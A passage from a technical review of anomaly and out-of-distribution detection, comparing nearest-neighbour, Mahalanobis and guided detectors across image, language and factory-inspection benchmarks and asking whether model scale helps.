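The main experiments used three image collections with several attributes labelled in each picture. Cars3D has 17,568 images of 3D car models, which vary in car model, camera elevation and camera azimuth (direction around the car). RaFD has 8,040 photographs of faces, which vary in identity, expression and head angle. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs, and the experiments used its labels for hair colour, hair style and beard style.

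Reiss and colleagues defined anomalies by one attribute at a time. To test expression, for example, they might train the detector only on happy faces and count every other expression as an anomaly, regardless of who the person is or which way they face. They repeated this with three different normal values of each attribute and averaged the results.

They scored each image by its distance to its ten nearest neighbours among the normal images. They then trained a linear probe on the same representation, this time with labelled anomalies. If the probe succeeds where the nearest-neighbour score fails, the representation does contain the relevant attribute, and the score is failing to pick it up. These are the AUROCs for DINO, the strongest of the representations on the two face collections:

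| Attribute that defines the anomaly | Nearest neighbours | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Cars3D: car model | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Cars3D: camera azimuth | 91.1% | 97.3% |
| Cars3D: camera elevation | 77.4% | 83.7% |
| RaFD: identity | 100% | 100% |
| RaFD: head angle | 99.9% | 100% |
| RaFD: expression | 60.0% | 89.2% |
| CelebA: beard style | 60.6% | 94.2% |
| CelebA: hair colour | 58.5% | 87.1% |
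| CelebA: hair style | 55.3% | 84.6% |

On CelebA, the nearest-neighbour score averaged 58.1%, not far above chance, while the probe averaged 88.7%. Four other detectors, including DN2 and PANDA, also did poorly on expressions, hair and beards. Most of them detected a new model of car almost perfectly, which is the kind of deviation the standard benchmarks test.

The gap between the two columns overstates how much irrelevant attributes hurt detection, though. The probe, unlike the nearest-neighbour score, is trained on labelled anomalies, and labels would help even in a representation without irrelevant attributes. The choice of score also matters, and Reiss and colleagues tried only nearest neighbours. They knew of an earlier suggestion that the Mahalanobis distance might do better, but answered it with their theorem instead of an experiment.

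Some of the probes also fell short, and Reiss and colleagues acknowledge that some of the representations were insufficient. DINO's probe reached only 83.7% on camera elevation, compared with 88.6% for DN2's. DINO probably doesn't encode elevation clearly, so a richer representation might be what that task needs. For hair style, the labels may be part of the problem, because the categories were bangs, receding hairline, straight hair and wavy hair, and one person can have both bangs and wavy hair.

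The experiments also never varied a model's size while holding its training fixed. Most of the detectors used ResNet-18, a small network. DINO used ResNet-50, whose representation is four times as long. DINO's nearest-neighbour scores were about the same as DN2's on Cars3D and roughly two points higher on the two face collections, but DINO was also trained differently, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of size. The results show that an unguided score can miss information that a representation contains, but not whether the problem gets worse as models grow.

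### Naming the right attribute, and the wrong one

In a second series of tests, Reiss and colleagues made one value of an attribute anomalous and all the others normal. They compared DN2 with a guided detector based on the method of Fort and colleagues. The guided detector fine-tunes its network on normal images, using their labels for one attribute, such as expression, to tell the values apart. It then scores new images by nearest neighbours as before. Its training data contain no anomalies, so if anger is the anomaly, the labels cover only the other expressions.

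They then ran the guided detector again with labels for the wrong attribute, which the last column gives in brackets.

| Attribute that defines the anomaly | No guidance (DN2) | Right attribute | Wrong attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car model | 87.9% | 96.8% | 67.1% (azimuth) |
| Camera azimuth | 82.4% | 84.1% | 70.3% (car model) |
| Camera elevation | 58.5% | 69.1% | 55.6% (azimuth) |
| Identity | 97.5% | 99.9% | 72.8% (head angle) |
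| Head angle | 97.7% | 100% | 99.8% (expression) |
| Expression | 54.7% | 70.8% | 55.3% (identity) |
| Beard style | 61.0% | 71.7% | 64.9% (hair style) |
| Hair colour | 50.1% | 58.6% | 54.2% (beard style) |
| Hair style | 51.4% | 55.5% | 52.4% (hair colour) |

The right guidance helped in all nine tests, by about seven points on average in each collection. Wrong guidance was always worse than right guidance, but worse than no guidance in only four tests. The big losses occurred in tests where the unguided detector had already done well. On CelebA, even the wrong labels helped a little, possibly because the network had learned to recognise ImageNet's objects, and fine-tuning it on any attribute of a face makes it attend more to faces.

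Wrong guidance doesn't necessarily erase the relevant attribute. After the network had learned to distinguish azimuths, a linear probe could still detect new car models with an AUROC of 98.0%, although the nearest-neighbour score had dropped to 67.1%. For camera elevation, the probe reached 88.6% without guidance but only 78.7% after the wrong guidance, so the fine-tuning seems to have destroyed some of that information.

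Naming the right attribute is often not enough either. With correct guidance on hair colour, the nearest-neighbour score was only 58.6%, against 88.3% for a probe. Training a network to separate known hair colours does not necessarily make it place an unfamiliar colour far from all of them.

### The same question with newer models

Yun, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Assisted Feature Transformation for Anomaly Detection*, ran similar tests on CLIP and other models trained on captioned images. In their version of CelebA, the normal photographs show blond people without glasses. The anomaly is a different hair colour in one test and glasses in the other.

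With a medium-sized CLIP model, nearest-neighbour scoring had an AUROC of 83.3% for hair colour and 83.0% for glasses, while linear probes reached 98.2% and 99.7%. When each method's threshold was set to catch 95% of the people with glasses, nearest-neighbour scoring also flagged 48% of the people without them, while the probe flagged 0.1%.

Narrow training data does not seem to fully explain the detector's errors on glasses. A detector that has seen only blond people could mistake brown hair for the anomaly, but when Yun and colleagues added people with other hair colours to the normal data, the AUROC for glasses rose only to 85.3%.

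They also built a guided detector that needs no labelled images. CLIP represents pictures and captions in the same space, so a user can write captions that mention different hair colours and find the directions in which the captions' representations differ most. The detector keeps only those directions of each image's representation, then applies the nearest-neighbour score. The next table shows how its AUROC changes as it keeps more directions. The last column is for Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which waterbirds are normal and landbirds are anomalies.

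| Directions kept | Glasses | Hair colour | Type of bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65.9% | 52.6% | 87.2% |
| 6 | 98.1% | 92.6% | 93.6% |
| 14 | 97.6% | 95.0% | 95.1% |
| 20 | 95.3% | 94.6% | 95.6% |
| 64 | 89.7% | 91.8% | 93.5% |
| All (no guidance) | 83.0% | 83.3% | 82.3% |

This is the Pima curve again, in a much larger model, and it is the most direct evidence for the trade-off. Within each column, only the number of directions changes, while the photographs, the network and the type of score stay the same. The best number differs between attributes, and finding it takes labelled anomalies, so Yun and colleagues say users must choose it by rule of thumb. A rough choice still helps, though, because every number they tried from 4 to 64 did better than keeping all the directions, for all three attributes.

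Wrong guidance made detection much worse here too. When the captions described backgrounds instead of birds, the AUROC for the type of bird fell to 59.5%, from 82.3% without guidance. Using captions to identify the background directions and remove them raised the unguided score only to 84.8%. Yun and colleagues suggest that real photographs vary in many more ways than the two that the dataset labels. If so, removing one irrelevant attribute leaves most of the others in place.

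The same tests on eleven models from five families give a first indication of how model size affects sensitivity to single attributes. The table compares the unguided scores of the smallest and largest models in each family.

| Family | Glasses | Hair colour | Type of bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT | 83.0% → 75.0% | 83.3% → 83.7% | 82.3% → 85.9% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt | 77.5% → 78.1% | 89.7% → 88.0% | 79.7% → 85.9% |
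| EVA02 | 76.2% → 75.5% | 88.3% → 86.0% | 86.0% → 88.7% |
| SigLIP | 75.8% → 70.0% | 85.4% → 83.4% | 83.6% → 79.2% |
| CoCa | 79.6% → 78.1% | 90.4% → 89.2% | 76.0% → 84.8% |

The larger model was worse at detecting glasses in four of the five families and worse at detecting hair colour in four, but better at telling landbirds from waterbirds in four. This fits the earlier contrast between the long beak and the squirrel, if a different type of bird changes many of the attributes that a model encodes and a pair of glasses changes only a few. The guided detector scored between 97.4% and 98.1% on glasses with all eleven models, so the larger models still encoded them.

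Still, many of the differences are only a point or two, and the models within a family can differ in more than size. The pattern is suggestive, but five pairs of models are too few to establish a trend.

### Adding irrelevant columns

An experimenter can add irrelevant attributes to a table of data on purpose. *ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022), a comparison of 30 detectors on 57 datasets, introduced a standard way to do so. It fills each new column with random numbers drawn uniformly from the range of a randomly chosen existing column. The labels stay correct, and the new columns contain no information about the anomalies.

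In this test, detectors without labels showed the drop of up to 10% mentioned earlier. With the same amount of noise, no fully supervised detector lost more than 5%. Han and colleagues attribute the difference to the labels, which let a supervised method learn which columns to ignore. This matches the results with linear probes.

*Anomaly Detection via Mean Shift Density Enhancement* repeated the procedure with 14 unsupervised detectors on 46 datasets. The noise ratio is the number of added columns divided by the number of original columns.

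| Detector | No added columns | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 91.0% | 91.9% | 91.2% | 87.2% |
| DAGMM (a neural network) | 82.2% | 78.1% | 70.6% | 63.9% |
| HBOS (one histogram per column) | 85.3% | 85.3% | 85.4% | 85.5% |

Adding a few irrelevant columns did not reduce the performance of nearest neighbours, which dropped only when the number of columns grew by 50%. This effect is weaker than one might expect from the no-free-lunch argument, but the test is mild, since adding 50% more columns lowers the ratio $\Delta^2/\sqrt d$ by only about 18%. The anomalies are also synthetic and typically deviate in many columns at once, so they resemble the squirrel example more than the long-beak example.

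HBOS probably held up because the noise was evenly spread. It estimates the density of each column separately and combines the results. Evenly spread noise has about the same density everywhere, so a column of it adds about the same amount to every input's score and hardly changes the ranking. Irrelevant attributes do harm by making the scores of normal inputs vary, and these columns hardly do that in HBOS. Bell-shaped noise would be a harder test for it.

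### Right for the wrong reasons

Photographs naturally contain many irrelevant attributes. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) traced which parts of two images make their representations similar. In photographs of fish, CLIP and two other pretrained models responded to the people in the picture rather than the fish. In photographs of garbage trucks, CLIP responded to a printed logo in the corner. The researchers tested classifiers built on these representations rather than anomaly detectors, but a nearest-neighbour anomaly score would rely on the same similarities.

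Kauffmann and colleagues also examined factory inspection, using five of the product categories in MVTec AD. Their main detector, which compares images pixel by pixel with no pretrained network, did surprisingly well, with an average F1 score of 0.92. F1 combines the share of defects caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect. They then split each anomaly score into contributions from coarse and fine detail. Most of the score came from the defect itself, but some came from very fine background detail unrelated to any defect.

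To see whether this mattered, they changed the software that shrinks the photographs before inspection. The new version also smooths them, which improves the picture but removes the finest detail. The share of defects missed rose from 4% to 26%, and the F1 score fell to 0.80. The F1 score of PatchCore, which does use a pretrained network, fell from 0.92 to 0.85.

Part of this damage is a calibration problem. The fine detail had raised every image's score, so when it disappeared, the scores of many defective parts fell below a threshold that the designers had set while the detail was still there. A new threshold might have recovered some of the loss.

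Blurring every image before scoring it undid most of the damage from the software change, giving F1 scores of 0.93 for the pixel detector and 0.96 for PatchCore. It also improved scores on the original images, from 0.92 to 0.94 for the pixel detector and from 0.92 to 0.97 for PatchCore. Calibration doesn't explain these results. The model of Reiss and colleagues predicts a gain of this kind when a designer removes irrelevant variation. Blurring is itself a prior, because it assumes that no defect is visible only in the finest detail, and a detector that uses it could miss a hairline crack.

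How far the score fell also depended on how the detector combined differences between pixels. The original version sums their squares. A version that sums absolute differences, which gives small deviations more weight, fell to 0.74 after the software change. A version that sums fourth powers, so that the largest deviations dominate, fell only to 0.83. All three had scored between 0.91 and 0.93 on the original images, so the usual test had not revealed this difference.

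## Do larger image and language models detect unexpected inputs better?

Larger models mostly do better on the usual OOD benchmarks. The comparisons on glasses and hair colour covered only five pairs of models, but several groups have run larger studies in which the unexpected inputs belong to new classes or come from new datasets. The conclusions of the two most detailed studies seem to conflict, but both can be right because the studies make different comparisons. Barkley and colleagues compare large models with small ones and conclude that scaling makes good detection possible without labels or fine-tuning. Li and colleagues conclude that scaling doesn't fix what is wrong with OOD detection, based on comparing detectors with the best result that a given representation seems to allow.

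### Frozen models without labels

The early evidence for scale depended on labels. Fort and colleagues fine-tuned their models on labelled classes, and their detection score also used the labels, because it measured the distance to the nearest class mean. Pretraining with labels also helped: of two image transformers fine-tuned to nearly the same accuracy, the one pretrained with labels scored 93.1% on detection and the one pretrained without them scored 88.8%. These results left open whether a larger model could detect near-OOD inputs without any labels.

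Barkley and colleagues tested this on 59 combinations of model and task. They kept each model's weights fixed and fitted two detectors to its representations of unlabelled normal data. One is the label-free Mahalanobis distance, and the other, ReSCOPED, uses the density around each input.

ReSCOPED trains a small diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from the representations. Such a network also provides an estimate of $s(z) = \nabla \log p(z)$, an arrow that points from $z$ towards denser regions of normal data. The detector then calculates

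$$T(z) = \frac{\lVert s(z)\rVert^2}{\kappa(z)}, \qquad \kappa(z) = -\operatorname{Tr}\nabla s(z),$$

where $\kappa(z)$ measures how sharply the log density curves at $z$. For a standard bell-shaped distribution in $d$ dimensions, $s(z) = -z$ and $\kappa(z) = d$, so $T(z) = \lVert z\rVert^2/d$. This is close to 1 for nearly all normal inputs, higher for inputs far outside and lower for inputs unusually close to the centre. Real representations can have other typical values of $T$, so ReSCOPED learns these from the normal data and flags inputs whose $T$ is unusual in either direction.

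The main image results are for DINOv3, a family of models trained without labels on about 1.7 billion images. The normal data are images from 200 ImageNet classes. The OOD images come from SSB-hard and NINCO, two collections of photographs of objects outside those classes.

| DINOv3 model | Length of representation | Mahalanobis, SSB-hard | Mahalanobis, NINCO | ReSCOPED, SSB-hard | ReSCOPED, NINCO |
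|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 384 | 71.4% | 70.0% | 61.7% | 61.2% |
| Base | 768 | 79.5% | 80.0% | 82.9% | 83.8% |
| Large | 1,024 | 86.5% | 90.8% | 85.5% | 91.0% |

The theorem of Reiss and colleagues predicts worse detection if the representation grows and the anomaly's shift $\Delta$ stays the same. Here the representation grew and detection improved a great deal, so the shift must have grown too. If the scores of normal and OOD images follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 70.0% means that the curves are about 0.7 standard deviations apart, and 90.8% means about 1.9. This distance is $\Delta^2/\sqrt{2d}$ in the theorem, so by this rough calculation $\Delta^2$ must have grown about fourfold as $d$ rose from 384 to 1,024.

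Barkley and colleagues saw something similar when they plotted the scores of CIFAR-10 pictures (normal) and CIFAR-100 pictures (OOD). The normal scores spread out more in larger models, as one would expect if these models encode more ways for normal pictures to vary. But the OOD scores moved outward even faster as model size increased. The OOD pictures therefore behave like the squirrel among the birds, which differs from normal photographs in many attributes at once.

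The gap between the two detectors' average results on ImageNet-200 also shrank, from 9.3 points for the small model to 3.7 for the base model (where ReSCOPED was ahead) and 0.5 for the large one. Barkley and colleagues explain that a weak representation may expose the relevant differences to only one type of detector, and which type depends on the dataset. In a strong representation, the differences are clear enough for both. They doubt that larger models simply make the data more bell-shaped, which would make the two scores nearly equivalent.

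They conclude that the choice of detector matters less as models grow. That conclusion rests on just two detectors, and neither has any information about which attributes matter, so both could miss the same anomalies. The choice does matter in smaller networks. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared many scores on classifiers for small images. The best type of score depended on how tightly the representation clustered each class and how far the OOD inputs were from the normal data.

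In one of the DINOv3 tests, detection got worse as the models grew. With CIFAR-10 as normal data and house numbers as the OOD inputs, the Mahalanobis AUROC fell from 99.7% for the small model to 99.0% for the middle one and 98.3% for the large one. ReSCOPED fell from 99.4% to 96.9%. Over the same three models, the Mahalanobis AUROC for CIFAR-100 pictures rose from 86.4% to 97.0%. Detection of house numbers is still excellent, but the share of pairs of normal and OOD images that the Mahalanobis distance ranks wrongly rose from 0.3% to 1.7%. Barkley and colleagues don't explain the decline. It could be the loss of sensitivity that Reiss and colleagues describe, although house numbers differ from animals and vehicles in so many ways that the Reiss theorem doesn't obviously predict it.

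### Language models

Barkley and colleagues found a similar trend in Qwen3, a family of open language models. They averaged a model's representations of all the words in a text and applied the same two detectors. In the CLINC150 test, normal inputs are requests that a virtual assistant supports, and OOD inputs are requests it doesn't support. The Mahalanobis AUROC rose from 85.6% with 0.6 billion parameters to 86.7% with 1.7 billion and 90.3% with 4 billion.

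Another test treated sentences from film reviews as normal and texts from other collections as OOD. The largest Qwen3 model scored 95.1% with the Mahalanobis distance. BERT, a far smaller model from 2018, scored 96.5% here but only 79.1% on CLINC150. Recognizing a film review may not require much understanding, so a larger model may add little.

Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, tested larger models, the LLaMA series with 7 to 65 billion parameters. When the unexpected texts came from a different kind of dataset, even the smallest model had an AUROC of about 99%. In a harder test, Liu and colleagues used requests to a virtual assistant about a single subject, such as banking, and treated half of the request types as normal and half as OOD. For example, a request for a transfer might be normal and a question about an account balance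 OOD. The table shows results for a score based on the angle between representations. "Missed" is the share of OOD requests that the detector accepts at a 5% false positive rate.

| LLaMA model | Banking: AUROC | Banking: missed | Travel: AUROC | Travel: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 89.1% | 59% | 88.7% | 74% |
| 13 billion | 90.3% | 51% | 92.2% | 73% |
| 30 billion | 91.0% | 42% | 92.8% | 52% |
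| 65 billion | 95.6% | 20% | 97.6% | 8% |

The largest model missed about a tenth as many travel requests as the smallest, so the practical gain is larger than it appears from the AUROC. Most of the improvement came with the last increase in model size. With the Mahalanobis distance, the 30-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the 13-billion-parameter one on both subjects.

Scale didn't improve every score, though. Liu and colleagues also scored inputs by the model's confidence, the highest probability it gives any permitted answer. With film reviews as normal data and other kinds of text as OOD, the AUROC of this score fell from 90.5% with 7 billion parameters to 77.6% with 65 billion, while both distance scores stayed at about 99%. The larger model represented the unfamiliar texts differently from film reviews but was still confident in classifying them.

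### Missing features and irrelevant ones

An unguided detector can fail because the representation lacks the relevant feature or because irrelevant features obscure it. To illustrate a missing feature, Li and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so it represented them almost identically, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%.

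To measure how much each problem contributes, Li and colleagues took four networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k and three OOD collections. These were ImageNet-OOD, which contains other kinds of object, the Textures collection and nature photographs from iNaturalist. Their method compares three AUROCs:

- **All features.** $A_{\text{all}}$ is the result of the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.
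- **Selected features.** $A_{\text{sel}}$ is the result of the same distance on a smaller set of directions. Li and colleagues pooled the normal and OOD images, found the directions in which the pooled representations vary most, and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever worked best.
- **Oracle.** $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the result of a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of both normal and OOD images, then tested on new ones.

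The error of the ordinary detector then splits into

$$1 - A_{\text{all}} = \underbrace{(1 - A_{\text{oracle}})}_{\text{indistinguishable}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{sel}} - A_{\text{all}})}_{\text{irrelevant features}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{sel}})}_{\text{other}} .$$

Suppose the three AUROCs are 75%, 86% and 90%. Of the 25 points of error, 10 arise because the oracle can't tell the images apart, 11 because the detector uses irrelevant features, and 4 for other reasons.

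Selecting the right features improved the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. For the two transformers of the four networks, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. This supports the no-free-lunch argument better than the earlier comparisons between nearest neighbours and linear probes, because the type of score stays the same and the OOD examples only determine which directions it uses.

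The selected directions didn't transfer to other datasets. For one of the transformers, the 32 directions that worked best on ImageNet-OOD made detection much worse on Textures and iNaturalist. Li and colleagues also couldn't find the right directions from normal data alone. They tried two existing scores designed to discount irrelevant features this way, but for the transformers these scores improved detection little or made it worse.

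Calling the oracle's error irreducible is a bit too strong. The oracle is a linear classifier, so it can only separate the two groups with a flat boundary, and a curved one might do better. The representations may therefore contain more useful information than the oracle's error suggests.

Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on twelve models. The largest was DINOv2 ViT-G/14, the generation before DINOv3, which was trained on 142 million images. Larger models generally did better, but on ImageNet-OOD the oracle's error shrank very slowly with model size and was still above 5% for the largest model. For every model, the best of six standard scores did worse than the oracle, and selecting features would have recovered much of the difference. At a 5% false positive rate, the largest model missed 45% of the ImageNet-OOD images even with the best of four confidence scores, while ResNet-50 missed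 77%.

These findings fit with those of Barkley and colleagues, whose largest DINOv3 model still scores only 86.5% and 90.8% on the two near-OOD collections. They didn't train an oracle, so their results can't show how much of the remaining error comes from irrelevant features. Scaling seems to improve detection both with and without guidance, but guidance still helped considerably at the largest size that Li and colleagues tested.

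### More parameters or more data?

Larger models usually train on more data, and often with newer methods, so comparing a small old model with a large new one doesn't isolate the effect of size. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) tested many models, including some that differ mainly in one respect, on the same five OOD collections. The table gives the average share of OOD images that the Mahalanobis distance missed at a 5% false positive rate.

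| Family | Base model | Base model, more labelled data | Large model, more labelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 45.7% | 35.7% | 25.3% |
| DeiT3 | 43.3% | 37.6% | 36.6% |
| CLIP | 40.2% | 33.5% | 29.7% |

More data helped all three families without any increase in model size, but it didn't help a fourth, EVA02, which went from 37.6% to 40.8%. Increasing model size then improved ViT by ten points but DeiT3 by only one, although DeiT3 is essentially the same kind of network trained with a different recipe. Janiak and colleagues also found that a model's classification accuracy poorly predicts how well it detects OOD inputs, even when accuracies differ by more than 10 points.

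Changes in training can matter as much as size. Barkley and colleagues compared three generations of DINO models of the same size, with CIFAR-10 as normal data. From DINOv1 to DINOv3, the Mahalanobis AUROC for house numbers rose from 76.1% to 82.9% to 99.0%, while for CIFAR-100 images it rose from 89.5% to 95.2% and then fell to 92.3%. Fine-tuning doesn't reliably help either. According to *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), a frozen DINOv2 model was far better than other foundation models of equal size, but fine-tuning it on ImageNet made it worse on three of four OOD datasets. Among models like CLIP, *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) finds that larger and newer ones are generally better, though results vary considerably.

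More pretraining data may help partly because it includes the "unexpected" objects. Li and colleagues compared 54 models and found a sudden jump in detection performance on ImageNet-OOD among those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with many more classes. Classification accuracy barely changed. ImageNet-OOD takes its images from ImageNet-21K, so these models had already been trained on the objects they were supposed to detect as unfamiliar. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a new dataset for OOD research, warns that pretrained models may have seen images similar to those in other benchmarks too, which would inflate their scores.

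The benefit of pretraining depends on the application. If a user wants to find dog breeds that are new to their dataset, a model that learned those breeds in pretraining helps, and the user has no reason to discount the result. But a factory looking for a defect that has never occurred before can't expect the same help.

### Unfamiliar images from a familiar source

Benchmarks can also be too easy when their OOD images come from a different source than the in-distribution images, because a detector may respond to the style of photograph instead of the unfamiliar object. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) avoided this by looking for mistakes in ImageNet itself. They found 655 images in its validation set that belong to none of the 1,000 classes, such as an aquarium fish called a Denison barb labeled "electric ray". These images are harder to detect than typical unfamiliar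 objects because somebody had once accepted each one as an example of an ImageNet class.

Rozumnyi and colleagues tried 21 scores on each of eight image classifiers. At a 5% false positive rate, ResNet-50 with its best score accepted 80.2% of the mislabelled images as normal. A DINOv3 model with seven billion parameters did clearly better, but it still missed 64.4%, the lowest figure among the eight. Even when the researchers included models like CLIP, no combination of model and score missed fewer than 51%.

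Shin and Kim explain that near-OOD images activate nearly the same features as the class they resemble. If so, a new kind of fish among known fish differs in far fewer of the attributes the model encodes than a squirrel among birds, so there is less signal for an unguided score to use.

### Deviations other than new objects

Neither Barkley and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested attributes such as facial expression or hair style, on which smaller models' AUROCs were sometimes close to chance. Nearly all of their OOD images show new kinds of object or come from a different dataset, and pretraining helps models on such tests.

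Larger models may still encode other deviations more clearly. *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* (2025) studies whether frozen models can recognise AI-generated images, which often show ordinary objects. A linear probe trained on 1,000 real and 1,000 generated images became steadily more accurate on images from other sources as DINOv3 grew from the small model to the one with seven billion parameters, but larger DINOv2 models brought little improvement. Because the probe learned from labelled fakes, the result shows only that the relevant information becomes easier to find with labelled examples. A detector trained without them could still miss it.

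Medical images provide a test without that guidance. *MaRS* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2026) uses frozen general-purpose image models to look for differences that would matter to a doctor. In one test, the normal images showed one broad category of skin lesion, and the OOD images showed another category, melanocytic lesions, which arise from pigment cells. With a small transformer, the best of nine detectors had an AUROC of 59.2%, although the same model detected images from an unrelated medical field almost perfectly.

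Di Salvo and colleagues compared small and base versions of two model families, one of them DINOv3, on the skin lesions and on chest X-rays, where adults were normal and children OOD. The larger models generally did worse with a version of the Mahalanobis distance that first scales all representations to the same length. They suspect that the detector couldn't estimate the covariance matrix reliably. Going from 384 to 768 numbers per image increases the distinct entries in that matrix from about 74,000 to 295,000, and the skin test had only 1,535 normal images. This problem is separate from the one in the theorem of Reiss and colleagues, where the detector is given the exact distribution of normal data.

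A shortage of data may not fully explain why the larger models did worse. MaRS, a method from Di Salvo and colleagues, trains a second network to reconstruct normal representations and applies the Mahalanobis distance to the reconstruction errors. Its performance held up much better in the larger models, even though it has to estimate a covariance matrix of the same size. The researchers suggest that subtracting the reconstruction filters out much of the ordinary variation between images. If so, irrelevant variation caused some of the larger models' drop in performance.

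## Does scale help in factory inspection, time series and tables?

Scratches on sheet metal, jumps in a sensor reading and odd rows in a database differ greatly from the new object classes that larger models detect well. Better pretrained encoders have considerably improved factory inspection, but few studies isolate the effect of model size. In time series, large pretrained models have often done no better than one-line formulas. In tables, a pretrained detector depends heavily on the artificial anomalies in its training data.

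### Factory inspection after MVTec AD

By 2025, the leading methods on MVTec AD and similar tests often differed by less than one percentage point. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder replacement with more than 8,000 images of eight products. It includes transparent and overlapping objects, products whose normal examples vary a lot, and extremely small defects. Some test images have lighting absent from the training images. MVTec, the company that publishes the dataset, keeps the labels for part of the test data secret and scores submissions on its own server.

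*Reproducing INP-Former* (Liang and Osorio Rivera, 2026) measures how much harder MVTec AD 2 is than MVTec AD. INP-Former uses a frozen DINOv2 encoder, summarises each image in six "prototypes" of its normal content, rebuilds the image's representation from them, and flags the parts it rebuilds badly as defects. Its AUROC fell from 99.7% on MVTec AD to 63.4% on MVTec AD 2, even after retraining on the new products. For drinks cans it was 52.5%, about the same as guessing. Six prototypes had worked well on MVTec AD, but a single prototype did slightly better on MVTec AD 2 (65.8%). These results come from one training run, so small differences mean little.

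The next table gives results on the secret test images. The measure is F1 for individual pixels, so a detector must also outline the defect.

| Method | Familiar lighting | Familiar and new lighting |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4% | 8.0% |
| SuperAD (2025) | 47.8% | 43.2% |
| ISVL (2025) | 53.8% | 51.4% |
| SuperADD (2026) | 57.4% | 54.4% |

The last row comes from *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026). Like PatchCore, SuperADD uses a memory bank of normal patches. Its encoder is a frozen DINOv3 model with about 840 million parameters. Its predecessor, SuperAD, used DINOv2, but Roming and colleagues also changed much else, so it's unclear how much of the gain of about ten points came from the encoder.

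Several of the other changes are priors about factory defects. SuperADD randomly brightens and darkens the training images so that the detector learns to ignore brightness. It joins broken lines in its output, assuming that scratches are continuous. It also examines large images in overlapping windows, because the position of a walnut in a pile doesn't matter. The windows improved results for most products but not for fabric or vials. They also limit the detector's view of the whole image, which may be one reason SuperADD often fails to notice when something is missing, such as the contents of a vial. Its F1 with familiar lighting ranges from 88% on fabric to 12% on cans.

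The table also makes PatchCore look further behind than it is. F1 depends on where the designer sets the threshold. AU-PRO avoids this by averaging the share of each defect that a detector marks across many thresholds. Here, the average covers only thresholds at which the detector wrongly flags at most 5% of normal pixels. By that measure, Liang and Osorio Rivera list PatchCore at 41.9% on the secret images with familiar lighting, ahead of their best INP-Former at 37.1%. But PatchCore used larger input images, and it scored only 28.8% when their width and height were halved.

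Resolution also mattered more than encoder size in Liang and Osorio Rivera's one direct comparison. On MVTec AD, replacing a small DINOv2 encoder with the next size up raised INP-Former's AUROC from 99.2% to 99.7% and its AU-PRO by 0.6 points, while doubling image width and height raised AU-PRO by 2.9 points. *MATCH* (2026), a method for inspecting products photographed from several angles, does at least as well with an older network, WideResNet, as with a small DINOv3 model. None of these studies varies encoder size alone on MVTec AD 2, where a larger encoder would have more room to improve the scores.

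### Training on artificial defects

Pretraining matters more when a factory has only one or two normal examples of each product. *Foundation Visual Encoders Are Secretly Few-Shot Anomaly Detectors* (Zhai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces FoundAD, a detector for this situation. It keeps the pretrained encoder frozen and trains a small second network, the projector, to undo artificial defects.

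Training starts with a normal image. In about half of the training steps, the software damages the image by a method based on CutPaste, which copies a piece of a picture and pastes it somewhere else. The encoder computes representations of the damaged and the original image, and the projector learns to turn the first into the second. At test time, the projector $\phi$ receives the representation $f$ of each patch of a new image, and the patch's score is

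$$\lVert \phi(f) - f \rVert^2 .$$

A normal patch should need little correction and therefore get a low score. The projector processes all patches together, so it can use the rest of the image as context. With one normal image per product, FoundAD reached an AUROC of 96.1% on MVTec AD, compared with 63.7% for PatchCore adapted to the same conditions.

The choice of encoder made a large difference. FoundAD scored 96.1% with DINOv3, 95.2% with DINOv2, 88.3% with the original DINO, 79.0% with CLIP and 73.1% with WideResNet. WideResNet does well in *MATCH* and in PatchCore, so an older network may be good enough when there are plenty of normal examples. The five encoders differ in their training data and methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

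CutPaste assumes that a defect is a local change in visible structure, and Zhai and colleagues restrict the pasted pieces to the object itself. They also found that the representation moves further from normal as the damaged area grows, which suggests that small defects are harder to detect. INP-Former has the same weakness. With a threshold two standard deviations above the average normal score, it caught only 64% of the 250 smallest defects in MVTec AD. FoundAD's typical failures include a screw in an unfamiliar orientation and harmless stains on the surface beneath a circuit board. When a transistor lacked pins, FoundAD found roughly the right place but could not outline what was missing. The researchers attribute this partly to the projector having no prior about the shapes of real anomalies.

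A more ambitious goal is a detector that needs no images of the product, and a large frozen encoder isn't enough to achieve it. Liang and Osorio Rivera applied an INP-Former trained on one collection of factory products, unchanged, to others, and its AUROC was 69.2% on MVTec AD and 51.5% on VisA, another inspection benchmark. Fučka, Zavrtanik and Skočaj (2026), in *AnomalyVFM*, reached 94.9% and 93.6% on the same benchmarks by training on 10,000 generated images.

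They make these images in three steps:

1. An image generator draws a normal object on a textured background, from lists of 100 objects and 50 backgrounds that a language model wrote.
2. The generator redraws a rectangle on the object with a defect that the language model considered plausible for it, such as "cracked" or "rotten".
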